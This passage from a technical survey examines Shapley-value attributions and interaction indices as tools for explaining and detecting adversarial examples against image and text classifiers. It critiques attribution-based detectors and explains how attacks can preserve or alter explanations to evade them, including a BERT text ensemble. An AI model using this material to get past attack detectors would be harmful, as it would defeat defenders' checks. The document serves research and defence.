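In later work, the group mostly replaces order-m interactions of pairs with the Harsanyi dividends of whole sets, which it calls AND interactions because a set's dividend takes effect only when all its members are visible. The order of an AND interaction is the number of members in the set, so "order" has a different meaning here. A dividend of three cells is a low-order AND interaction but appears mainly in high-order interactions between pairs, so results about one kind of order don't automatically carry over to the other.

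*Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) lists as an axiom that the dividends add up to the output. The change in output under attack is therefore the sum of the changes in the dividends. With n features there are 2ⁿ dividends, so the explanation is useful only if most are negligible.

*Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that 80% to 95% of the dividends were close to zero in networks for image and tabular data. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) added OR interactions, which take effect when at least one feature in a set is visible. If the output rises by 1 when either or both of two features are visible, describing this takes three AND terms (1, 1 and −1) but only one OR term. With ten such features,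 one OR term replaces 1,023 AND terms.

To use both kinds of interaction, Cheng and colleagues split each output into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the split that minimized the total absolute size of all interactions. They counted an interaction as salient if its absolute size exceeded 5% of the largest one. On average, about 22 interactions were salient for an MNIST image and 46 for a CIFAR-10 image.

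The group also emphasises that the interactions reproduce the network's output on every masked version of an image. This alone is not evidence about the network, because there are 2ⁿ masked images and 2ⁿ interactions, so the interactions can reproduce any list of outputs, including random numbers. However, a small number of large interactions is enough to reproduce the outputs approximately, and this does need explaining.

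Part of that sparsity may come from the fitting procedure. Besides choosing the split, Cheng and colleagues allow each output to be corrected by up to 4% of the difference between the outputs for the fully visible and fully masked images, in order to remove noise. But the dividend of a set with s members adds and subtracts 2ˢ outputs, so with five members the corrections could shift it by up to 128% of that difference. Cheng and colleagues found nearly the same interactions with limits of 3%, 4% and 5%, but all three limits allow large shifts. Running the procedure on an artificial function with many known interactions would show how often it wrongly reports a sparse explanation.

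#### Stability under attacks and noise

Zhou and colleagues come closest to running the missing noise control. They used projected gradient descent to attack four networks: AlexNet and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, and two simpler networks on tabular data. Among the interactions that were salient on the clean input, those with more members (higher order) changed sign more often. They then added Gaussian noise and found that the variance of an interaction grew roughly exponentially with its order.

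Large sets are thus unstable even without an attack, which suggests that their sensitivity isn't specific to adversarial perturbations. But Zhou and colleagues didn't compare attacks and noise of equal size on the same measure, so an attack may still affect large sets more than expected from its norm.

The definition also explains some of the instability. Each added member doubles the number of outputs in a dividend's formula, so the dividend's variance would double too if each output had an independent error of the same size. Errors on overlapping masked images are correlated, so the growth will usually differ, but exponential growth needn't reflect a particular weakness in what the network learned.

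Cheng and colleagues measured relative stability as the average size of an interaction under noise divided by its standard deviation. Stability again fell with order. They argued that this is not simply because larger sets contain more noisy features, since larger sets also contain more signal. In a test on CIFAR-10, the noise in a set's pixels was about the same fraction of the signal at every order.

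The reply shows that the inputs are comparable, but equal noise in the inputs doesn't produce equal noise in their joint effect. Take an interaction that is exactly the product of s features, each with an average of 1 and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average product is 1, and its variance is

$$(1 + 0.1^2)^s - 1$$

Stability is 10 for a single feature and about 3.1 for a product of ten. This fall can be genuine, because a network that computes a ten-way product would be fragile in this sense. But the fall results from multiplying noisy quantities, and it would occur however the network was trained.

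Low-order interactions also agreed better between networks trained for the same task. Chance explains part of this, since there are fewer possible pairs than sets of five. But Cheng and colleagues point out that there are as many sets of m features as sets of n − m, and the smaller sets still agreed better. Sumiyasu and colleagues found that for ResNet-18, stronger high-order interactions were associated with better transfer of attacks to other networks. This is the opposite of what the better agreement of low-order interactions might suggest, but they measured order by the size of the context rather than the size of the set.

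Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to training in *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*. A Bayesian neural network uses a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed number. Ren and colleagues approximate this uncertainty by adding random perturbations to the inputs and early layers of an ordinary network, and argue that interactions among many features are harder to learn because the perturbations disturb them most. In their experiments, Bayesian networks had weaker high-order interactions than ordinary ones. They suggest that this could make Bayesian networks more robust, but their argument concerns random perturbations, and an attacker can perturb the input in a direction that random noise would almost never take.

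#### When sparsity is proven

The group has also proved that AND interactions must be sparse under three conditions, which *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) restates:

1. The network has no interactions above some order M.
2. Its average confidence is higher when less of the input is masked.
3. Its confidence doesn't fall too sharply on masked inputs.

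The first condition is that the network has no interactions of the very highest orders, on the grounds that such patterns are complex, overfitted and unlikely to be learned in practice. Cheng and colleagues concede that it is hard to check strictly whether a real network satisfies the conditions, and that the proof doesn't cover AND and OR interactions used together.

Attacked images may violate the second condition. On a clean image, revealing more cells usually makes the network more confident in the true class. On an attacked image, it also reveals more of the perturbation, and results from Ren and colleagues (2021) suggest that the curve of confidence in the true class bends downwards as the last cells appear. If confidence actually falls, the condition fails and the proof no longer guarantees a sparse explanation of the true class's score. The guarantee may still hold for the wrong class,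 whose score the attack raises.

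## Whether attributions reveal that an attack took place

An attack that changes a network's answer also changes how the network responds to parts of the input, so it may produce an unusual attribution map. Several detectors rely on this premise. The defender has only the input that arrives and no clean copy to compare it with, so these detectors can work only if the maps of attacked inputs differ from those of clean inputs in general, not just from the map of the same input before the attack.

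### The spread of a map

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, based a detector on leave-one-out attributions. The attribution of a pixel value is the fall in the predicted class's probability when zero replaces that value:

$$\phi_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{(i)})$$

Here c is the class that the model predicts for the image x, and x₍ᵢ₎ is the image with value i set to zero. In the Shapley average this is the term for a feature that arrives last, which is why Ren and colleagues explain such detectors by high-order interactions. The simplest version of the detector works in three steps:

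1. Compute the attribution of every value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them, so this takes 3,073 evaluations of the model.
2. Measure the spread of the attributions by their interquartile range, the 75th percentile minus the 25th.
3. Flag the image if the spread exceeds a threshold.

Most CIFAR-10 images attacked with C&W had a wider spread of attributions than an arbitrary clean image. Yang, Chen and colleagues conjecture that attacks push images into unstable regions, where small changes strongly affect the model's output.

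Low confidence would produce the same effect. With two classes, a small change in the margin changes the predicted class's probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much. If masking a pixel shifts the margin by 0.1, the probability changes by 0.024 when p is 0.6, but only by 0.0002 when p is 0.998. An attack that stops just past the decision boundary leaves p near 0.5, which makes every attribution larger. The spread may then add little information beyond the predicted probability.

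If this explanation is right, the detector should fail when an attack makes the model confident in the wrong class, and Yang, Chen and colleagues report that it does. They therefore also use the network's middle layers, which they expected to retain some uncertainty even when the final answer is confident. For each masked image, they record how much individual neurons in these layers change. They then calculate the spread of each neuron's changes and combine the spreads using logistic regression. This needs no further evaluations of the model because it uses the same masked images.

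They tested the multi-layer detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against six attacks. For each attack, they trained it on 1,000 attacked images and their clean originals, and tested it on another 1,000 pairs. The table gives the results for the C&W attack. The AUC is the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, and the other columns give the share of attacked images detected at three false-alarm rates.

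| Dataset and network | AUC | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 1.000 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.995 | 86% | 98% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.977 | 33% | 84% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.967 | 33% | 70% | 92% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.958 | 7% | 66% | 88% |

The AUC barely changes from row to row, but the detection rate at 1% false alarms falls from 98% to 7%. Performance at low false-alarm rates matters most if attacks are rare. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate, which is 86 in the second row and 7 in the last. If one image in a thousand is an attack, about one alarm in 13 would be genuine in the second row and one in 144 in the last.

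These results also depend on training the detector on the attack it will face. In a second experiment on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet, Yang, Chen and colleagues varied how far ahead C&W had to put the wrong class, so that the attacked images had about the same range of confidence as clean ones. At 10% false alarms, the detector caught 59% of these attacks, while the three rival detectors caught 19% to 28%. The same trained detector caught 97% of high-confidence attacks but only 34% of low-confidence ones. High-confidence attacks probably disturb the middle layers more, which would make them easier for the multi-layer version to catch.

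### Classifiers trained on SHAP values

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, used the whole pattern of attributions instead of a single measure of spread. They applied SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values in machine-learning models, to the neurons of the network's second-to-last layer. This produces a grid, which they call a signature, with one row per neuron and one column per class. They generated attacks with randomly chosen methods, settings and target classes, then trained a neural network to separate the signatures of clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, they report an AUC of about 97% and good detection of attack methods absent from the training data.

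Fidel and colleagues expected attacks to change mainly the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described, so an attacked image's signature should mix patterns from the true and predicted classes. In their example, the signatures of clean car images have five prominent rows. The signature of a car image perturbed so that the network classified it as a cat kept two of these rows and gained part of a pattern typical of cats. They call their interpretation of this example speculation. They also projected the signatures of CIFAR-10 images into two dimensions and found ten clusters of clean images, one per class, and a separate cluster of attacked images.

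It is less clear that the attributions are what makes this detector work. In most classifiers, the class scores are a linear function of the second-to-last layer. If a_i is the activation of neuron i, ā_i its average over reference images and W_ji its weight for class j, the neuron's Shapley value for that class score is

$$\phi_i^{(j)} = W_{ji}\,(a_i - \bar{a}_i)$$

Each row of the signature is then one number, the neuron's deviation from its average, multiplied by fixed weights. Explaining the softmax probabilities instead complicates the formula, but the signature still depends only on the activations once the model and the reference images are fixed. It therefore can't contain any information that the activations lack, although it may be easier to learn from. Training the same detector directly on the activations would show how much the Shapley values contribute.

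### Attacks Meet Interpretability

The best-known test of such a defence, *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao et al., 2018), concerned face recognition. Tao and colleagues searched a network for neurons that respond to attributes a person would recognise, such as the eyes or the nose, and made a second version of the network that amplifies these neurons and weakens the others. The system flags an image if the two versions disagree about the face. The idea is that an attack depends on the other neurons, so weakening them changes the network's answer, while a correct answer depends on recognisable attributes and stays the same. They reported detecting 94% of attacks of seven kinds, while flagging about 10% of clean images.

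Carlini (2019) replied in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* that the defence was ineffective. Untargeted attacks reduced its detection rate to 0%, even without taking the defence into account. The 94% figure therefore applied to the particular attacks tested, not to attacks in general.

The defence's failure shows that an attack can succeed without producing the disagreement that the defenders expected. It doesn't refute every detector based on attributions, because the defence works with neurons instead of attribution maps and, as Yang, Chen and colleagues note, applies only to face recognition. Yang, Chen and colleagues raise a related objection to an earlier detector, a neural network trained on saliency maps. An attacker with full access can look for an image that fools the classifier and the detector at once. The same objection applies to the signatures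 of Fidel and colleagues and to the spread of a leave-one-out map, because an attacker who knows the detector can calculate its score too.

### Detection without the attacked model

By 2025, some detectors no longer used the attacked model. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates 51 statistics from the image alone. Nine describe its frequencies, 39 its brightness gradients and two its edges and texture, and the last measures how far the image lies from a set of normal ones. A small classifier with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters then labels the image as adversarial or normal. Its accuracy was 97.8% to 99.75% when the training and test images came from the same attack, and 86.17% to 99.6% when they came from different ones. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent, C&W and DAmageNet, a published set of adversarial images.

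FeatureLens also uses SHAP, but only to explain which of the 51 statistics led its detector to flag an image. The Shapley values don't show what the attacked model responded to, and they would be the same for any model the defender wanted to protect.

These attacks can be detected without attributions because the perturbation leaves traces in the pixels, such as extra energy at high frequencies. An attribution detector might be detecting the same traces indirectly, so its success is limited evidence that attacks recognisably change how a model reaches its predictions.

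Researchers have also continued to develop detectors that examine the attacked model. In their review, Yang, Liu and colleagues describe one that uses attribution maps from several layers to locate the perturbation, and another that checks for inconsistencies between saliency maps and the model's attention. They consider such methods usually accurate when the defender has full access to the model, but poor at transferring to other models and unfamiliar attacks. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that detecting adversarial examples is about as hard as classifying them correctly. If so, a simple statistic is unlikely to solve the problem.

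### Attacks on explanations

An attacker can break the link between predictions and explanations in two ways, and they have opposite consequences for a detector.

| | Map looks normal | Map looks unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction correct | no alarm needed | false alarm |
| Prediction wrong | missed attack | detected attack |

A prediction-preserving attack changes the map but not the answer, which moves an input from the top left cell to the top right. An explanation-preserving attack changes the answer without making the map look unusual, so the input ends up in the bottom left cell. Only the second kind produces a wrong answer that the detector misses. The first kind can still do harm indirectly if it causes so many false alarms that the defender raises the threshold or ignores the warnings.

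#### The prediction stays and the explanation changes

Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) were among the first to show that small perturbations can alter explanations, and Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) manipulated explanations while penalising changes in the prediction. Sarpong and Commey now consider it well documented that an attacker can produce arbitrary attribution maps while barely changing the prediction.

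Most early attacks needed access to the model's weights and took many steps. The attack in *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) needs only the model's predictions and explanations, and takes a single step. It blends parts of an image from the runner-up class into the original at 3% to 15% strength. *EXIAA* tested the attack on ImageNet images with ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, using three explanation methods: gradient saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. The blended images changed the explanations more than random noise of the same strength did, and the effect was larger on the transformer.

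Their measure is the total absolute change in the map as a percentage of the original map. A person could draw the same conclusion from both maps even when this value is high. If a finely speckled map shifts sideways by one pixel, the total change can approach 200%, although the map still highlights the same object.

Pesce and colleagues give a medical example of the danger. Someone alters a patient's data so that a diagnostic system still names the right disease but highlights a different cause, and the doctor prescribes the wrong treatment. An attribution map can mislead its reader even when the prediction is correct, and a strange map alone is not evidence that the prediction is wrong.

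#### The prediction changes and the explanation stays

*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) credits Noppel and Wressnegger (2023), among others, with identifying explanation-preserving attacks. The axioms of the Shapley value don't rule out these attacks. Suppose a clean photograph gets a "cat" score of 5, with 4 points from the ear and 1 from the background. An attack could lower that score to 3 and give "fox" a score of 5, again with 4 points from the ear and 1 from the background. In both cases the attributions for the predicted class add up to its score, and the two attribution maps are identical.

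To evade a detector, the attacker only needs a map that looks normal for the class the model now predicts, even if it differs from the original map. Keeping the old pattern might even make detection more likely if the detector uses all the class scores, as that of Fidel and colleagues does, because a signature typical of cars would accompany the prediction "cat". If the detector measures only the spread, the attacker just has to keep that one number within its usual range, which many different maps would do.

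If the attacker makes the attribution maps of attacked inputs look like those of clean ones, the detection rate falls to the false-alarm rate. The presence or absence of an alarm then doesn't change the odds of an attack. A normal map is therefore reassuring only if the defender has reason to think the attacker couldn't have manipulated it.

### Substituted words with low relevance

An attacker can change a text classifier's label by replacing a few words, and the new words can receive low relevance even if the attacker doesn't try to hide them. Suppose "terrific" contributes 3 points towards "positive" in a film review and "trite" contributes −1. If the attacker replaces "terrific" with a neutral word, the score falls from 2 to −1, and input attribution assigns the whole negative score to "trite", which the attacker didn't change. Perturbation attribution would assign the 3-point fall to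 the substitution, but calculating it requires the original text, which the defender doesn't have.

Wang and Jia measured how often attributions miss substituted words. They used TextFooler, an attack that replaces the most important words until the label changes and is not designed to hide its substitutions from an explanation. In one short film review, the changes included "musing" for "reflection" and "deserve" for "deserves", and the label flipped from positive to negative. They then listed the ten words with the highest Shapley values and counted how many of the substituted words appeared on the list.

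| Dataset | Average number of words replaced | Share of replaced words on the list | Share of the list that was replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 2.5 | 86% | 24% |
| AG News (short news items) | 11.0 | 52% | 43% |
| IMDb (full film reviews) | 14.3 | 24% | 25% |

A list of ten words can't include all of 14 replaced words, but on IMDb only about a quarter of the listed words were replacements, so the list had room for many more. The attacks targeted an ensemble built from a BERT language model, while the Shapley values explained the BERT model alone, which may account for some of the missed words. EnsembleSHAP, which explains the ensemble, did only slightly better on IMDb, finding 29% of the replaced words.

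### Guarantees from voting

Wang and Jia also give a guarantee against explanation-preserving attacks, which they describe as the first. It applies to models that decide by voting. The ensemble repeatedly picks k of the input's d features at random, masks the rest and asks a base model for a label. The most common label wins. EnsembleSHAP calculates each feature's importance from the same votes:

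$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d}\,\Pr\big(\text{the base model votes for the winning label} \mid \text{feature } i \text{ is visible}\big)$$

These scores add up to the winning label's share of the vote. They rank the features in the same order as the Shapley values of a game in which v(S) is that label's share when only the features in S are available. They don't satisfy the dummy axiom, so a word with no influence still gets a positive score. Calculating the scores takes only about 0.03 seconds because the ensemble has already collected the votes.

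A four-word sentence shows why an attack is difficult to hide. The classifier receives two words at a time and outputs the majority label over the six possible pairs. Before the attack, it labels only the pair {2, 3} "negative", so the output is "positive" by five votes to one. The attacker replaces word 1, which changes the labels of all three pairs that contain it to "negative". The output is then "negative" by four votes to two.

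| | Word 1 (replaced) | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance for "negative" before the attack | 0 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Importance for "negative" after the attack | 3/12 | 2/12 | 2/12 | 1/12 |

The attacker can change only votes in which the replaced word is visible, and each vote gained for "negative" raises that word's importance. Because the prediction and the attribution map both come from these votes, the attacker can't adjust them as independently as in an ordinary network.

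The general argument compares a lower bound on the altered features' total gain in importance with an upper bound on any unaltered feature's gain. Δ is the winning label's lead before the attack, as a share of the votes. With two labels, the attacker has to switch at least Δ/2 of the votes, so the total importance of the altered features rises by at least Δ/(2k). An unaltered feature can gain importance only from votes in which an altered feature is also visible, which limits its gain. If the first bound is high enough relative to the second, some altered features must rank among the most important. The certificate gives a minimum number r of altered features that must appear among the e most important whenever a change to at most T features overturns the label.

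For images, Wang and Jia treated each 14 × 14-pixel patch as one feature, kept 5% of the patches visible in each of 10,000 votes, and listed the most important 5%. The table shows the average certified share of altered patches on the list.

| Dataset | Accuracy on clean images | One altered patch | Up to three | Up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 90% | 77% | 64% |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 94% | 96% | 89% | 84% |
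| ImageNet-100 (100 ImageNet classes) | 70% | 86% | 74% | 63% |

For text, the certified share rises as the list gets longer and falls as the attacker is allowed to alter more words. All the certificates are statistical because the ensemble samples its votes, and the default confidence level for text is 99%.

#### What the certificate leaves open

The guarantee covers attacks that alter a few features by any amount. Most of the image attacks discussed so far change almost every pixel slightly, which alters every patch, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

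The printed proof also has a gap when there are more than two labels, because it assumes that the new winner must gain at least half the old winner's lead. Suppose "cat" has 50% of the votes, "fox" 30% and four other labels 5% each. If 21% of the votes move from "cat" to the four other labels, split equally, "fox" wins by 30% to 29% without gaining any votes. The altered features then need not become more important for "fox". The proof works for two-label tasks such as SST-2 and IMDb, but all three image datasets have at least ten labels, so their certified rates need an additional argument.

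Even if the image results are correct, they overstate how many successful attacks there are to detect. With 5% of the patches visible in each vote, at least one of five altered patches appears in about 23% of the votes. Switching all of those votes changes the lead by at most 46 percentage points, so no such attack can overturn a larger lead. According to the printed formula, certifying all five patches requires a lead of at least 42 points. For nearly every image with a full certificate, therefore, altering five patches couldn't have changed the prediction. The averages cover the whole test set, so such images probably account for much of the 84% on ImageNette.

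A defender who receives a suspicious image can't calculate its certificate, because the formula uses the votes on the original image. The list of important features doesn't show whether an attack took place either, because EnsembleSHAP returns the top 5% of patches for every image, clean or attacked. What Wang and Jia call certified detection means that the list would include some altered patches if an attack had succeeded. Someone who already suspects an attack would know where to look first, but would still need other evidence that it took place.

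## Whether the numbers describe what the model computed

An attribution map can mislead even when nobody has tampered with it. It is faithful only if it matches what the model computes, and a map that highlights a dog's head can look right without being faithful. Wang, Lin and colleagues argue that Shapley-based explanations of attacks deserve trust because only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms of efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity. They say that Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, two popular heat-map methods, have no theoretical support for their correctness, and they call the Shapley value more objective than a gradient.

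### What the axioms guarantee

The uniqueness theorem applies only after someone has chosen the players and given every coalition a value. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) states this condition explicitly. If v(S) were defined as the number of red pixels in S, the resulting shares would satisfy all four axioms without involving the network. The axioms ensure that v(N) − v(∅) is divided consistently, but they don't ensure that v measures anything of interest.

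Wang, Lin and colleagues prove that slicing each pixel's change preserves linearity and efficiency, but the numbers they computed may violate symmetry and the dummy axiom, even in their own game. The earlier example, in which a squared pixel took two thirds of the credit, breaks symmetry. The dummy axiom can also fail. Suppose u₁ and u₂ run from 0 to 1 as two units change, and the gain in margin is u₁(1 − u₁)u₂. The gain is 0 whenever unit 1 is wholly present or wholly absent, so both units should get 0. As the number of slices grows, the estimates instead approach −1/6 for unit 1 and +1/6 for unit 2.

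The contrast with gradients is also less sharp than they suggest. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that, if the model is smooth enough, any attribution method that satisfies the axioms of completeness (another name for efficiency), linearity and sensitivity equals the gradient times the input, plus a remainder. The remainder can be large when features interact. For the product x₁x₂ with a baseline of zero, the gradient times the input gives the whole product to each feature, while the Shapley value gives each of them half.

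### Choosing the players

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that changing the list of players alone can change the Shapley values. Suppose a model takes three features, A, B and C, and C always equals B. Rewriting the model to use B in place of C would not change its output on any realistic input, but it can change the Shapley values of A and B. If B were a protected attribute and C a perfect proxy for it, two fairness audits of what is effectively the same model could produce different numbers.

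The grid does the same thing to a perturbation. Suppose an attack gains 6 points of margin only if it perturbs both the ear and the background. With one unit for each, both get 3. Now let a finer grid divide the ear into two halves:

| How the grid treats the ear | Ear in total | Background |
|---|---|---|
| one unit | 3 | 3 |
| two halves, both needed | 4 | 2 |
| two halves, either one enough | 2 | 4 |

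Dividing the ear into two grid cells doesn't change the network, the image or the perturbation, but it can change whether the ear, the background or neither is the more important region. None of these rows is an error. A coarse grid always changes both halves of the ear together, while a fine one also counts images in which only one half has changed. An attribution to "the ear" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the grid, and a ranking that stays the same across several grids is better evidence than one from a single grid.

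### What an absent feature looks like

For input attribution, the biggest choice is what to put in place of an absent feature. There are two common answers:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Here S̄ is the set of absent features. The interventional value v_int fills them with values drawn without regard to the visible features. The observational value v_obs uses only values that are likely given the visible features.

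Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, which averages 0 across images and is 1 in this one. The model outputs the first pixel's value. The interventional Shapley values are 1 for the first pixel and 0 for the second. The observational values are 1/2 each, because knowing the second pixel reveals the first, even though the model never reads the second.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between observational and interventional values a catch-22. Observational values can credit features that the model ignores, and computing them exactly would require a separate distribution for each of the 2ᵈ subsets of d features. Interventional values avoid these problems but test the model on impossible inputs. For example, if a dataset's third feature is always the product of the first two, replacing it independently gives combinations that never appear in the training data. The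 model's output on these combinations may be unrelated to how it handles real data, and a dishonest developer can exploit this to make a discriminatory model look fair.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the two value functions suit different questions, and they tested each where it should do best. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, which credits only features the model uses. In another experiment, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a cancer drug. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40, because it spread credit to correlated genes that the fitted model had ignored.

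This is a good reply to the claim that having two value functions discredits the Shapley value. It also suggests using the interventional version for attacks, since an explanation of an attack concerns a particular model and should be true to it. The most common software uses this version, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026). But the reply doesn't solve the problem of impossible inputs, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the link between model and game as a source of controversy.

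*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that exact Shapley values can give weight to features that are irrelevant to a prediction and no weight to relevant ones. For example, an alarm sounds if either of two sensors fires. Each sensor independently fires half the time, and today only sensor 1 fired. Sensor 1's reading guarantees the alarm, so sensor 2 is irrelevant in the paper's sense. But the average output is 3/4 when neither reading is known and 1/2 when we know only that sensor 2 didn't fire. Sensor 2 therefore contributes −1/4 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, and its Shapley value is the average of the two, −1/8.

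*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concluded from such cases that Shapley values for explainability are "fundamentally flawed". Létoffé and colleagues blamed only the value function and proposed others that avoid the known failures. In the sensor example, a value function that equals 1 when the known readings guarantee the alarm and 0 otherwise gives sensor 2 a score of 0. *The Explanation Game* (2025) takes the same position as Létoffé and colleagues and adopts one of the new value functions. Sensor 2's −1/8 isn't clearly a mistake, though, because its silence did make an alarm less likely for someone who hadn't yet seen sensor 1. Whether that effect should count depends on what the user wants to know.

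### What a complete attribution can't reveal

Changing the value function doesn't help if the user wants to know how the model behaves near an input. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score equal to 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. A person with x = 1 scores 2 and the average score is 0, so x gets an attribution of +2. That person might reasonably try to raise x further, but the score is already at its maximum.

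Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues turned this kind of example into a theorem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), a user sees only the attribution and must decide between two possible behaviours of the model near an input, such as rising or falling with a feature. They consider every method that is complete and linear, which includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. For any rule the user might adopt,

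$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the chance of recognising the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when the first is present. Both are worst-case values over all the models the user considers possible. A user who ignores the attribution and flips a coin does equally well.

The idea of the proof is easy to see with one feature, an input at 1 and a baseline at 0:

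1. Completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0).
2. Draw any shape for f close to 1, rising or falling.
3. Bend f somewhere between that neighbourhood and 0, so that f(0) takes whatever value is needed.

Any local behaviour can therefore occur with any attribution. The theorem requires a model class rich enough to contain these bends, which ReLU networks can produce, and a baseline outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

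A worst case may never arise in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, changed individual features by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image results are weaker evidence about exact Shapley values, because the software approximated those values by masking groups of pixels, while the test changed single pixels.

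They recommend querying the model directly. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random queries would detect such an effect over 90% of the time for one feature, but they estimate that ten features would take about 20,000 queries.

In its defense, the Shapley value does not divide up local slopes, but users do read the values as if it did. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect.

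#### Does the theorem cover explanations of attacks?

The theorem covers input attribution with a black or averaged baseline, which is far from the image. Perturbation attribution is different because its baseline is the clean image. If an attack changes each pixel by at most 16/255 and the user asks about changes of up to that size, the baseline lies inside the neighbourhood and the theorem's assumption fails. If the user asks about changes of 1/255 around the attacked image, the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood for pixels that the attack changed by more than 1/255, and the theorem can apply.

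An attribution can be uninformative even when the theorem doesn't apply to it. The three versions of the cat attack in the first section had the same Shapley values, although restoring one block corrected the classification in only some of them.

#### When explanations are informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what an explanation reveals about a model beyond its prediction. They start with all the functions consistent with the prediction and keep those that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex, as measured by how well its functions can fit random labels. SHAP fails this test for decision trees in general but passes for shallow ones. Gradients fail for differentiable functions in general but pass when the gradients and curvature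 are known to be small.

Their results concern tabular data, and they leave image classifiers to future work. If the same pattern holds there, comparing normal and adversarially trained networks becomes harder. Adversarial training tends to make a network smoother, so a gradient-based explanation could describe the adversarially trained network more accurately than the normal one. Part of any difference between the two networks' maps could then come from the quality of the explanations.

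### Masked images and partial perturbations

Input attribution runs the network on images with some cells replaced. If a black square covers part of a white cat, some pixels drop from 1 to 0, and the square adds sharp edges that weren't in the photograph. The network's output may depend on those edges. Filling the cells with average values or a blur softens the edges, but an image with half its cells blurred is still unlike the training data.

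In perturbation attribution with an L∞ limit of 16/255, every partial perturbation changes each pixel of a real photograph by at most 16/255, about a sixteenth of the largest change that black square can make. A person would see the same cat in every coalition. The baseline is the clean image the attacker started from, so it needs no arbitrary colour. Perturbation attribution is therefore the better choice for finding which changes caused the error whenever the clean image is available.

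However, networks can behave abnormally even on images very close to real ones, which is why adversarial examples exist, and the partly perturbed images lie in that same region. Restoring some cells but not others also leaves faint edges along the grid that weren't in the original attack, and these may affect the network's output. An adversarially trained network was trained on complete perturbations, not partly restored ones.

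An attacker allowed to change only half the cells would optimise those cells to work without the others, so partial perturbations also differ from the attacks that a restricted attacker would choose. Attack-cost attribution accounts for this, but perturbation attribution doesn't. Perturbation attribution also doesn't show which features the network detected in the perturbed cells. If changing the ear raises the margin by 5 points, the change might have removed a cue for "cat" or added one for "fox".

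### Sampling error and the choice of score

Even when the game is well chosen, the estimated index can be wrong because researchers sample contexts instead of using all of them. In the three-unit attack from the section on pairwise interactions, units 1 and 2 have a surplus of −2 without unit 3 and +4 with it, and the true index is +1. An estimate from ten randomly drawn contexts is negative about 17% of the time. With a hundred contexts, it is negative less than 0.1% of the time.

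Searching for strong interactions makes the problem worse. A 16 × 16 grid has 32,640 pairs of cells. If none of them interacted and the estimates had independent, normally distributed errors, the largest estimate would still be about four standard errors from zero. A list of the strongest pairs should therefore include estimates from a second, independent sample, which would reveal pairs that are on the list by chance.

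More sampling can't settle which score to use. Consider two units, two classes and the margin of the wrong class over the true one. The loss is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. The table evaluates the same four images with four different scores, all of which rise as the attack does better:

| Units present | Margin | Loss | Log-probability of the wrong class | Success (1 or 0) |
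|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −4 | 0.02 | −4.02 | 0 |
| unit 1 | −1 | 0.31 | −1.31 | 0 |
| unit 2 | −1 | 0.31 | −1.31 | 0 |
| both | +1 | 1.31 | −0.31 | 1 |
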